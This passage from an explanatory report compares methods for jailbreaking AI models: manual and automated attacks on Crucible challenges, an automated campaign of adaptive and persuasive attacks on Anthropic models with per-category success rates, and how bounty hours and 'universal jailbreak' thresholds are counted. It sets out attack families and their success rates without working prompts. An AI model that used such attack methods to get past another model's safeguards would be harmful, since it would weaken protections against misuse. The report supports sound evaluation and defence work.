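Useful finds sometimes come from outside the few leaders, as nine people contributed to the fifth group of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues identified. But a tester who finds a single fault that nobody else would have noticed gets little credit on a leaderboard that counts breaks. To measure how much lower-ranked testers add, organisers would have to publish which weaknesses only one tester found.

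### Manual and automated attempts at the same challenges

Crucible's users could type their attacks by hand or write a program to send them. Mulla and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. A typical challenge was to extract a secret that the model had been instructed to withhold. For each pair of user and challenge, the researchers checked whether the user eventually solved it.

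Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand. They used automation in only about one in twenty user-challenge pairings. The median time to a solution was 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions.

The gap in success rates is hard to interpret because users chose their own method. People tend to solve easy challenges by hand before a program is worth writing, which makes the manual method look better. But someone who writes a program is probably more skilled or determined than someone who leaves after three prompts. The researchers' initial sorting rule also labelled sessions with ten or fewer attempts as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Many people who gave up early therefore counted as manual failures,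 and part of automation's advantage may come from persistence.

Attackers who keep trying often succeed, even though most attempts fail. On Crucible, only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users solved 49% of the challenges they tried. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for teaching models which instructions take priority, came with a test in which 127 paid remote workers in the United States made an average of 33 attempts on each of 271 tasks against GPT-5-Mini. They succeeded on 36% of the tasks but in only 1.5% of attempts. A campaign in which many people each make a few attempts could miss weaknesses that a smaller, more persistent group would find.

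Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think up promising attacks and have programs try the variations, but their own figures give this only limited support. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. The combined group may have done worse because people switched methods when they got stuck, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

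In this comparison, "automated" mostly means that a person wrote a program and chose what it should try. *AIRTBench* (2025) went further by having AI agents attempt 70 challenges from the same platform. In later experiments, one AI model attacks another with no human expert involved.

### An automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests

Nicola Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran such an experiment on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (Franco, 2026, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*). The 7,826 harmful requests covered 55 subcategories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. The attackers were open-weight models with their refusal training removed.

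Franco used four families of attack. Two were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed its approach in response to the target's answers. A third made a single attempt to present the request persuasively, and the fourth applied fixed disguises to it. Only the persuasive family and one of the adaptive families covered the full list for all three models.

A scoring model first flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then rated each flagged answer, which counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated it harmful. The judges differed widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% of the flagged answers harmful, and GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful. In one part of the experiment, only 15.5% of the flagged answers counted as jailbreaks, so relying on the scoring model alone would have produced a count more than six times as high.

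| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, persuasive attack | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate, adaptive attack, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Much of Fable 5's lead under adaptive attack came from giving no answer. When it did answer, the attack worked about as often as against Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the models still differed widely when only answered attempts were counted.

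Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came from adaptive and persuasive attacks. Franco made 46,956 attempts on each model with fixed disguises and confirmed only 80 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 17 of Fable 5. One family of adaptive attacks found 667 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 in 7,826 attempts, although each attempt could involve several prompts. Most of the adaptive attacks that succeeded did so within the first one or two steps, so letting the attacker continue added little.

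The broad list exposed different weak points in each model. Across the adaptive and persuasive attacks, 9.24% of attempts on cybersecurity topics succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5's worst subcategory was misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded, while 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation succeeded against Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity experts testing only their own subject could have found Fable 5 very robust and missed its weakness on misinformation.

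Franco confirmed 620 jailbreaks of Fable 5, although Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreak after more than 1,000 hours of outside testing. The two results are compatible because Franco counted each harmful answer to a single request, whereas a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Franco also did not model the output filters and monitoring that a released product may have.

The rates have other limits. Nobody checked the judges' decisions by hand at scale, and the panel never saw answers that the first scorer had missed. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may be due to a stronger attacker. A software fault also stopped one set of attacks on Fable 5 about halfway through the subcategories, and Franco abandoned another against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

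### Whether programs can replace large human campaigns

Franco's experiment is good evidence that automated attackers can cover many topics. A program can make the same number of attempts on every topic and repeat them for each new model. People in an open contest choose what to attack based on their interests and the prizes, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this left effort unevenly spread across models and scenarios.

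But a program can test thousands of topics while trying only a few kinds of attack. All four of Franco's attack families were already public, so the results show how well the models resist known methods, but much less about what a person with a new idea could do.

Automated attackers can also repeat variations of one attack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with attacks not used in the retraining.

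The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In its worst test, attackers succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because a program that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new words. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen tasks already known to be vulnerable, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

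This fault may be fixable. The same researchers built a program that earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique it has not used before. If such programs can invent techniques as well as vary existing ones, human testers will lose much of their remaining advantage.

The claim that people still outperform automated attackers rests mainly on experience with earlier systems. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* that people consistently outperformed automated methods in tests of frontier models. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and automated attackers improve with the models that run them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the narrower claim that contests are especially useful against models that already resist known, fixed attacks, because dedicated people adapt. Automated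 attackers can now adapt to some extent as well.

People also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming has no standard definition of success and that automation should therefore support human judgement. It adds that automation could limit people's opportunities to build expertise. That would be a serious problem if the field depends on a few skilled testers.

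None of these experiments gave experts, a crowd and a program equal time and money against the same safeguards, although FAR.AI, a research organisation, has compared expert-guided with random search. On present evidence, programs are better for checking known kinds of attack across many topics. The case for using people depends on their finding new kinds, and past discoveries support hiring a few skilled testers more than assembling a crowd. For instance, the UK institute's team needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single cyber questions on Fable 5.

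Large contests may still be worthwhile because they help organisers find people to hire. The press release for the Arena's relaunch, listed in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, describes the $300,000 contest as a challenge to find "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". Fredrikson told Kahn that even an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The new Arena includes beginners' challenges and a route into paid testing work.

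## Hours of testing: how they are counted and reported

An hour of testing is an hour that one person spends trying to get past a model's safeguards. Developers can rarely measure these hours directly, because bounty hunters work from home, take breaks and sometimes plan an attack without using the model. Most published totals are therefore estimates, and developers often report other measures of effort alongside or instead of them.

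Suppose the publisher holds a 48-hour contest in which 50 readers try to make its chatbot name a murderer. They spend an average of two hours each, for a total of 100 hours of testing, and send 6,000 messages. The 48 hours are elapsed time, and would be the same if only one reader had taken part. The numbers of readers and messages are easy to count but don't show how long anyone worked. Only the 100 hours measure that, and the publisher has to ask the readers for their times or infer them from when they sent their messages.

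### Whose hours they are

A thousand hours of testing can represent very different amounts of useful work. One specialist working 40 hours a week would take 25 weeks to reach that total. In that time, the specialist would learn which requests the classifiers block and abandon many approaches, and could spend days refining a promising one. A thousand newcomers who gave an hour each would reach the same total, but they would all start from nothing, and many would spend the hour learning the interface and trying well-known tricks that the classifiers already catch.

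Some jailbreaks take much longer than an hour to develop. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give two examples from bounties on Anthropic's classifiers. Participants estimated that it took 30 hours to discover the only serious weakness found in the final version, and 100 hours to discover the only universal jailbreak of an earlier version. A crowd of newcomers may well include someone with an original idea, but that person also needs time to make it work.

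Skill and tools also affect what testers find. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the same classifiers and found no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A program that sends a request every ten seconds makes 360,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, and 100 copies running in parallel can make the same number in ten hours of elapsed time. The program's hours mainly measure computing power and are a poor guide to how many different kinds of attack it tried.

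### The Fable 5 campaign

Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that the external bounty involved over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of those hours probably come from the public bounty on Gray Swan's platform. According to the system card, that bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, four days before the release, and Anthropic believed that these corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". This is a looser claim than "over 1,000 hours", since 700 hours would also be on the order of 1,000.

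Participants in the public bounty found no universal jailbreak, but they found two task-specific ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. They spent the bounty's 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, though a reader of the announcement could easily think they attacked Fable 5 itself. The private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

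Dividing 1,000 hours by 100,000 attempts gives an average of 36 seconds per attempt. That is very little time for a task such as compromising a target system, which can take the model many steps. Participants probably ran several attempts at once, gave up on many as soon as the classifiers blocked them, or resubmitted an attack with small changes. Because they could not rewind, each correction may have counted as a new attempt. The average could also come from a few people spending days on careful attacks while many others sent a handful of quick ones.

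If the 2,000 submissions to the private bounty also took 36 seconds each, they would total 20 hours. The true figure could be much higher, because vetted testers may have prepared each submission more carefully. Even at half an hour each, the total would be only 1,000 hours.

Other outside testers described their work in different units.

| Testers | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
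| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, probably on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No jailbreak on one ransomware task |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting one attack and about five trying another | One software exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
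| UK AI Security Institute | The launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |

The times reported for these efforts can't simply be added up. "Five days" could mean 40 hours of work by one person or 200 hours by a team of five. The scope of the testing also varied. 10a Labs spent its 20 hours on one task with established techniques, while bounty participants could choose from a series of tasks.

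The UK institute appears to have achieved more in a few hours than the public bounty did in about 1,000 hours, partly because they counted success differently. The institute's first jailbreak got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, while bounty participants had to get the model to complete a task. In two more days of work, the institute's testers sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute cautioned that its time and effort were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. It had little time for the tests and spent part of those two days preparing tools, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

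Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a response to a government order prompted by a reported jailbreak, soon gave a larger total of "thousands of hours". The two figures are compatible because the first covers the bounty, while the second adds up the work of the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams in the weeks before launch.

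The statement doesn't break down this total. The outside efforts in the table probably took less than 2,000 hours, even if several people worked full days for Trajectory Labs and the UK institute. Much of the rest presumably came from the US government and Anthropic's staff. If the total includes the running time of Anthropic's automated attacker, which could take up to 400 turns per run, it mixes human hours with machine hours.

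### Estimating hours from usage logs

Anthropic has not explained how it converted the Fable 5 attempts into hours, but it published a method for an earlier bounty. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, divided time into equal intervals, which they called buckets. They counted a tester as active throughout any bucket in which that person sent at least one query. Their estimate was

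estimated hours = *d* × *N*,

where *d* is the length of a bucket in hours and *N* is the number of active buckets, added up over all the testers.

The result depends heavily on the bucket length *d*. If a tester sends messages at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:31, the first two fall into one five-minute bucket and the third into another, so the tester gets credit for ten minutes. With half-hour buckets, the messages also fall into two buckets, but the tester gets credit for an hour.

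To choose a bucket length, Sharma and colleagues asked testers during the bounty how many hours they had worked. They paid $50 for each response and told testers that the payment did not depend on the number of hours. 69 testers responded, and Sharma and colleagues picked the bucket length that brought these testers' total hours, as calculated from the logs, closest to the total they had reported.

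The researchers then estimated how far off the method might be. They drew 100,000 random samples from the 69 respondents, with repeats allowed, and refitted the bucket length each time to get a range of possible totals. To check this range, they repeatedly split the respondents into groups of 45 and 24, fitted the method to the larger group and predicted the smaller group's hours. The middle 90% of the range should have contained the smaller group's reported total about 90% of the time. They had to use about the middle 99.9% to reach that rate, so the original 90% range had greatly understated the error.

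The researchers' final estimate for all testers was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is just below the bottom of this interval, so it is cautious. But the interval doesn't account for exaggeration, and the researchers acknowledge that if the 69 respondents overstated their hours, the estimate for all testers is too high. Automated use was a smaller problem, since removing queries that arrived too fast for a person to have typed them changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

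Cunningham and colleagues used the same approach a year later, but with five-minute buckets. They estimated 1,736 hours for about 198,000 attempts, which works out at nine or ten attempts per active bucket, or one every 32 seconds. Each active bucket counts in full, whether it contains one query or 50. This method would therefore count 24 hours a day for an unattended program that sent one query every five minutes, but none of the time a tester spent planning an attack on paper.

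At the same ratio, the 100,000 attempts in Fable 5's public bounty would take about 880 hours. Anthropic's public demonstration in early 2025 averaged 44 seconds per chat, and at that rate the attempts would take about 1,230 hours. Both results are on the order of 1,000 hours, so Anthropic may have estimated the Fable 5 hours from past experience.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty and the public demonstration

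Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples, which a language model writes according to a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The first bounty on them lasted about two months and had results by February 2025. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each.

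Participants had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic received 113 reports and paid $95,000 in total. None of the reported jailbreaks drew answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

One report at first appeared to succeed because a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers to the model let participants see a short stretch of text after the output classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, which is defensible in a study of classifiers, although the text would have been just as useful to an attacker.

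The bounty also tested a prototype that was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which therefore showed that a very strict system could withstand this group. A later version blocked far fewer harmless requests, but Sharma and colleagues evaluated it with automated attacks, so the bounty hours do not apply to it.

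Anthropic then ran a public demonstration, an eight-level challenge, from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants attacked a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 300,000 chats, totalling about 3,700 hours. Each level was a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another of the four used a method that Anthropic judged borderline universal, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer and adapt the method for some questions.

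If testers worked at an even pace, they had spent about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day. A report written that evening would have looked much like the one on the earlier bounty. Conditions also changed during the week, because the first two days of testing were unpaid and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on 5 February.

In some ways, the demonstration was easier to attack than a released product would be. Participants learned straight away from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With a released product, it could have noticed people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the weaknesses they found. An attacker would therefore probably get further in an hour on the demonstration than in an hour on a released product.

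Anthropic's later accounts do not clearly separate the two exercises. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a bug bounty on the first classifiers produced one universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's 2025 accounts report none from the bounty and one from the demonstration. Comparing that jailbreak with the hours spent on the bounty would therefore use the wrong total.

### The next-generation classifiers

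In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported bounties on four successive systems. They gave total hours only for the last one and compared all four by number of queries. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
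|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| A cheap first classifier backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system, with a detector inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The researchers prefer this rate because the systems received unequal amounts of testing, so a raw count of weaknesses would make the least-tested system look the safest. They also excluded queries from participants whom the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, since some of these people may have been using the free access for other purposes.

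A rate per query has its own weakness, because it can fall even when the safeguards are no stronger. If testers start using scripts that send ten small variations of every attack, the number of queries rises tenfold and the rate can fall to a tenth of its former value. The rate for the final system is also based on a single discovery, so a second would have doubled it.

For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the bounty's eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for jailbreaks that worked on only some of the questions. The samples probably made each hour of testing more productive. The lower rewards for partial success may have led testers to abandon attacks that would previously have been counted.

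### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. This is the largest total of human hours in any of these campaigns, but it covers a much wider range of work. OpenAI ran three groups of campaigns: research before deployment, tests of the safeguards for software developers, and tests inside ChatGPT. The subjects included violent attack planning, jailbreaks, biological weapons and prompt injection.

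Testers spent some of these hours comparing models. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security talked to GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, without knowing which was which. They rated the newer model as safer 65% of the time. In another campaign, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt-injection weaknesses and reported 47, of which OpenAI considered ten notable. The 5,000 hours therefore combine different kinds of testing, and OpenAI does not present them as a single search for jailbreaks.

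For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. GPUs are the chips that run AI models, and OpenAI gave the figure in hours on an Nvidia A100 or the equivalent. One A100 would need about 80 years to do this much work, and 1,000 would need about a month. The figure is 140 times the hours of human testing for GPT-5, but it counts computing time, so the ratio does not measure how much more thoroughly OpenAI searched.

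OpenAI has also described its testing by type. It bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. It checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked and ran new automated attacks with its latest internal tools.

Microsoft's red team, which tested GPT-5 separately, did not report total hours. It reported several weeks of work, more than 70 internal experts and almost a million adversarial conversations, most of them presumably automated. Gray Swan and the UK institute likewise measured their 2025 agent contest by the number of people and attempts. These measures avoid the uncertainty of estimating hours, but readers cannot tell how long a typical participant worked.

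The totals that do exist imply the following averages.

| Campaign | Reported hours | Reported people or attempts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier bounty | 4,720 (mean estimate) | 183 active testers | 26 hours per tester |
| Public demonstration | About 3,700 | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | 11 hours per person, 44 seconds per chat |
| Final next-generation classifiers | 1,736 | About 198,000 attempts | 32 seconds per attempt |
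| Fable 5 public bounty | On the order of 1,000 | About 100,000 attempts | 36 seconds per attempt |
| GPT-5, all campaigns | Over 5,000 | Over 400 people | About 12 hours per person |

Effort in red-teaming campaigns is usually very uneven, so few testers will have worked close to the average number of hours. An average of 11 hours could come from a group in which most people tested for an hour and a few worked all week.

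### What a report of testing hours should include

A total number of testing hours is much more informative when the developer says who the testers were and how the hours were divided among them. The number of active testers is more useful than the number invited, which was more than twice as large in the first classifier bounty. The share of hours worked by the ten busiest testers would show whether the total reflects sustained work or many short visits. Developers should also say whether they measured the hours, asked testers to report them or estimated them from logs, and should report machine time separately.

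How testers are paid affects how they spend their hours. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their bounty paid participants as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. A tester who reached that level had no financial reason to look for a stronger attack. Anthropic introduced hourly pay when it extended the private Fable 5 bounty. Hourly pay gives testers a reason to continue when success seems unlikely, but less reason to work quickly.

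Access and feedback affect how much a tester can do in an hour. Participants in the classifier bounties could send queries by script, while those in the Fable 5 bounties could not. In the first classifier bounty, most participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, while the demonstration's automated grader gave a verdict on every attempt.

The report should identify the exact version of the model and safeguards that people attacked, and give the rate at which that version refused harmless requests. Without the 44% refusal rate, a reader of the first classifier study could have mistaken its prototype for a nearly finished product. The developer should also state what would have counted as success, since a stricter definition makes it easier to report that nobody succeeded.

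When a developer repairs a model during a testing campaign, the hours before and after the repair are spent on different systems. Suppose testers spend 900 hours on a model and find a universal jailbreak, the developer fixes it, and they spend another 100 hours without finding a second. The developer could truthfully report 1,000 hours of testing and no known universal jailbreak in the released version, even though testers spent only 100 of those hours on that version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the weakness and tests again. This is good practice, but it makes a single total harder to interpret unless the developer says when it made each repair.

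The publisher could report all of this in a short paragraph without helping anyone attack the chatbot. It might write: "Ten experienced testers and 40 newcomers spent about 100 hours, estimated from their messages, testing the version of 3 March. Three people accounted for 60 of those hours. The testers used the public website and received no feedback beyond the chatbot's replies. We offered £500 for any single wording that revealed the murderer in at least 20 of our 25 novels, but nobody won the prize. We changed nothing until the contest ended."

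### Legal duties and reporting standards

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to make their safeguards withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, covering how they assessed and reduced its risks and how far independent evaluators took part. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

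California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

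Neither the code nor the Californian law defines an hour of testing or requires developers to report the total number of hours. A developer could disclose that outside organisations had tested its safeguards without saying whether they worked for a day or a month.

Voluntary standards are more detailed but mostly address other questions. STREAM, which a group of researchers proposed in 2025, lists what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, so it doesn't cover how long people spent attacking the safeguards. Under the UK institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, developers should state what the safeguards must achieve, document the evidence that they achieve it, and plan how to reassess them after release. A developer that followed these principles would have to set its criterion for success before testing began,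 but could still choose how to count the hours.

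## What counts as a successful jailbreak

The number of jailbreaks a campaign reports depends on what its organiser counts as one. Anthropic's first classifier bounty set ten dangerous questions, and Sharma and colleagues scored the 113 reports by two standards. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions when answers needed half as much detail as the model gave without safeguards, but none succeeded on more than five when answers needed about as much detail. Anthropic could have counted those nine as serious jailbreaks, but it announced none because it was looking for one that worked on all ten questions.

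Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they use compatible definitions of success and graders apply those definitions accurately. Their example is a medical study comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Adding patients would not fix the comparison, because the two figures measure different things.

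### The safety margin, and minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies a jailbreak by the kind of request it unblocks. Its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards divides requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, are also part of a security professional's ordinary work, but Anthropic blocks them until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, help defenders more than attackers. Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

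Anthropic blocks requests in the safety margin so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The margin includes many low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The crime publisher could create a safety margin by blocking every suspect's name, not just the murderer's. A prompt that made the chatbot name an innocent suspect would then be a minor jailbreak, because it would get past the classifier without revealing who the murderer is.

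Anthropic calls a jailbreak of Fable 5 minor if it unblocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests beyond it, but none of the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

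A model with a larger safety margin blocks more harmless requests, which can increase the number of minor jailbreaks. If a mystery publisher's chatbot blocked every character's name instead of only the murderers' names, readers might report three times as many successful wordings without identifying any more murderers. A raw count would then make the more cautious system look weaker.

The boundary between narrow and universal is less clear. Anthropic's system card defines a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak got answers to single questions but could not reliably complete long tasks, so how broad it looks depends on whether one counts answered questions or completed tasks. Results also depend on which attacks are used. Another outside partner also tested single requests, using 30 publicly known jailbreaks,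 and Fable 5 complied with none.

### Three thresholds for "universal"

The UK AI Security Institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, though its trends report doesn't specify the minimum share of requests it must work on. The institute has reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and says these jailbreaks reliably drew answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

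FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain. Models were tested on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests are for dangerous technical details, with no stated purpose, and the other half are less technical but plainly harmful. A jailbreak could therefore reach the threshold of 54 requests by succeeding on all 36 of the less technical ones and only 18 of the technical ones.

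Anthropic's classifier bounties required testers to succeed on every question in a fixed set, with ten questions in the first bounty and eight in the later ones. A single difficult question could therefore decide the result. In the first bounty, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, even when half the detail was enough to count as success.

The required level of detail can also vary within one study. Cunningham and colleagues report that four jailbreaks of their first system answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. For their third system, they say only that no bounty jailbreak answered all eight with *similar* detail. This is a stricter test, so some of those jailbreaks may still have counted as universal under the first system's rule.

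A hypothetical example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a jailbreak gets detailed, relevant answers to 60% of harmful requests, and half of those answers are correct. Without safeguards, the same model would answer every request, and 80% of its answers would be correct.

| Rule | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple success rate | 60% success | Wrong answers count too |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not universal | The answers are much less accurate than without safeguards |
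| FAR.AI, if the rate is 60% in every domain | Not universal | No domain reaches 75% |
| FAR.AI, if the rate is 80% in one domain and 55% in the other four | Universal | One domain is enough |
| Anthropic's first classifier bounty | Not universal | It answers six questions out of ten |
| Anthropic's later classifier bounties | Neither universal nor "high-risk" | It answers about five questions out of eight, and "high-risk" requires more than five |
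| Anthropic's cyber tasks for Fable 5 | Narrow, or minor if the tasks are within the safety margin | Faulty attacks fail, so it completes only 30% of tasks |

The classifications depend on further assumptions. If the unguarded model were also right only half the time, the jailbreak would meet the UK institute's standard of accuracy, and the institute would have to judge whether 60% of requests was a wide enough range. The rows for the classifier bounties are based on the assumption that wrong answers contain enough of the expected detail to pass. Otherwise, the jailbreak would score only three out of ten in the first bounty.

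### Compliance, accuracy, usability and added value

Suppose a publisher's chatbot is meant to keep the murderer in a novel secret. A reader who gets it to give any name has made it comply, but the name may be wrong. A correct answer may also be unusable, for example if it is a clue that only a devoted fan could decipher. Even a correct and clear answer adds nothing if a newspaper review has already named the murderer.

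All the campaigns described here measure compliance, but measure accuracy less consistently. FAR.AI's human graders accepted a technical answer if it was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, but no expert had to check it. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess accuracy or how much the answers would help an attacker. For its classifier bounties, Anthropic checked whether an answer contained facts that the unguarded model tended to give, so an answer that repeated the model's mistakes could score well. Its hacking tasks for Fable 5 are a better test of accuracy, because an attack with a serious error usually fails.

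Some jailbreaks make a model much less accurate, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. But the UK institute's universal jailbreaks preserved most of the model's accuracy, and Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the tax disappeared as models became more capable. Evaluators therefore need to measure the loss for each jailbreak.

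Whether a novice could use the answers is harder to test. Sharma and colleagues argue that novices need reliably accurate answers because they can't check them. They also need detailed, specific instructions for nearly every step they can't manage alone. This is why Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks. For example, if a process has ten steps and a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of producing a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers may do better, since they can try again or find missing steps elsewhere.

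No bounty participant had to show that a novice could follow the answers. Testing this requires giving novices a task and measuring how well they do. In a UK AI Security Institute study of laboratory protocols for recovering viruses, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that had only the internet. But the study measured how much the models helped, which may differ from how much a particular jailbreak would help.

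Added value depends on what other tools can do at the time. When Amazon researchers reported a technique that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw when no other tool could find it would have added a great deal, but the same answer would add nothing today because every scanner detects it. FAR.AI's threshold and the classifier bounties do not involve comparing each answer with what existing tools can do.

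### Grading by people and by models

Large campaigns produce far more answers than experts can read, so organisers usually have a model grade them. For its classifier bounties, Anthropic collected answers to each question from a model without safeguards. Another model turned those answers into a rubric, a list of the facts a useful answer should contain. The grader then counted how many of those facts appeared in a participant's answer.

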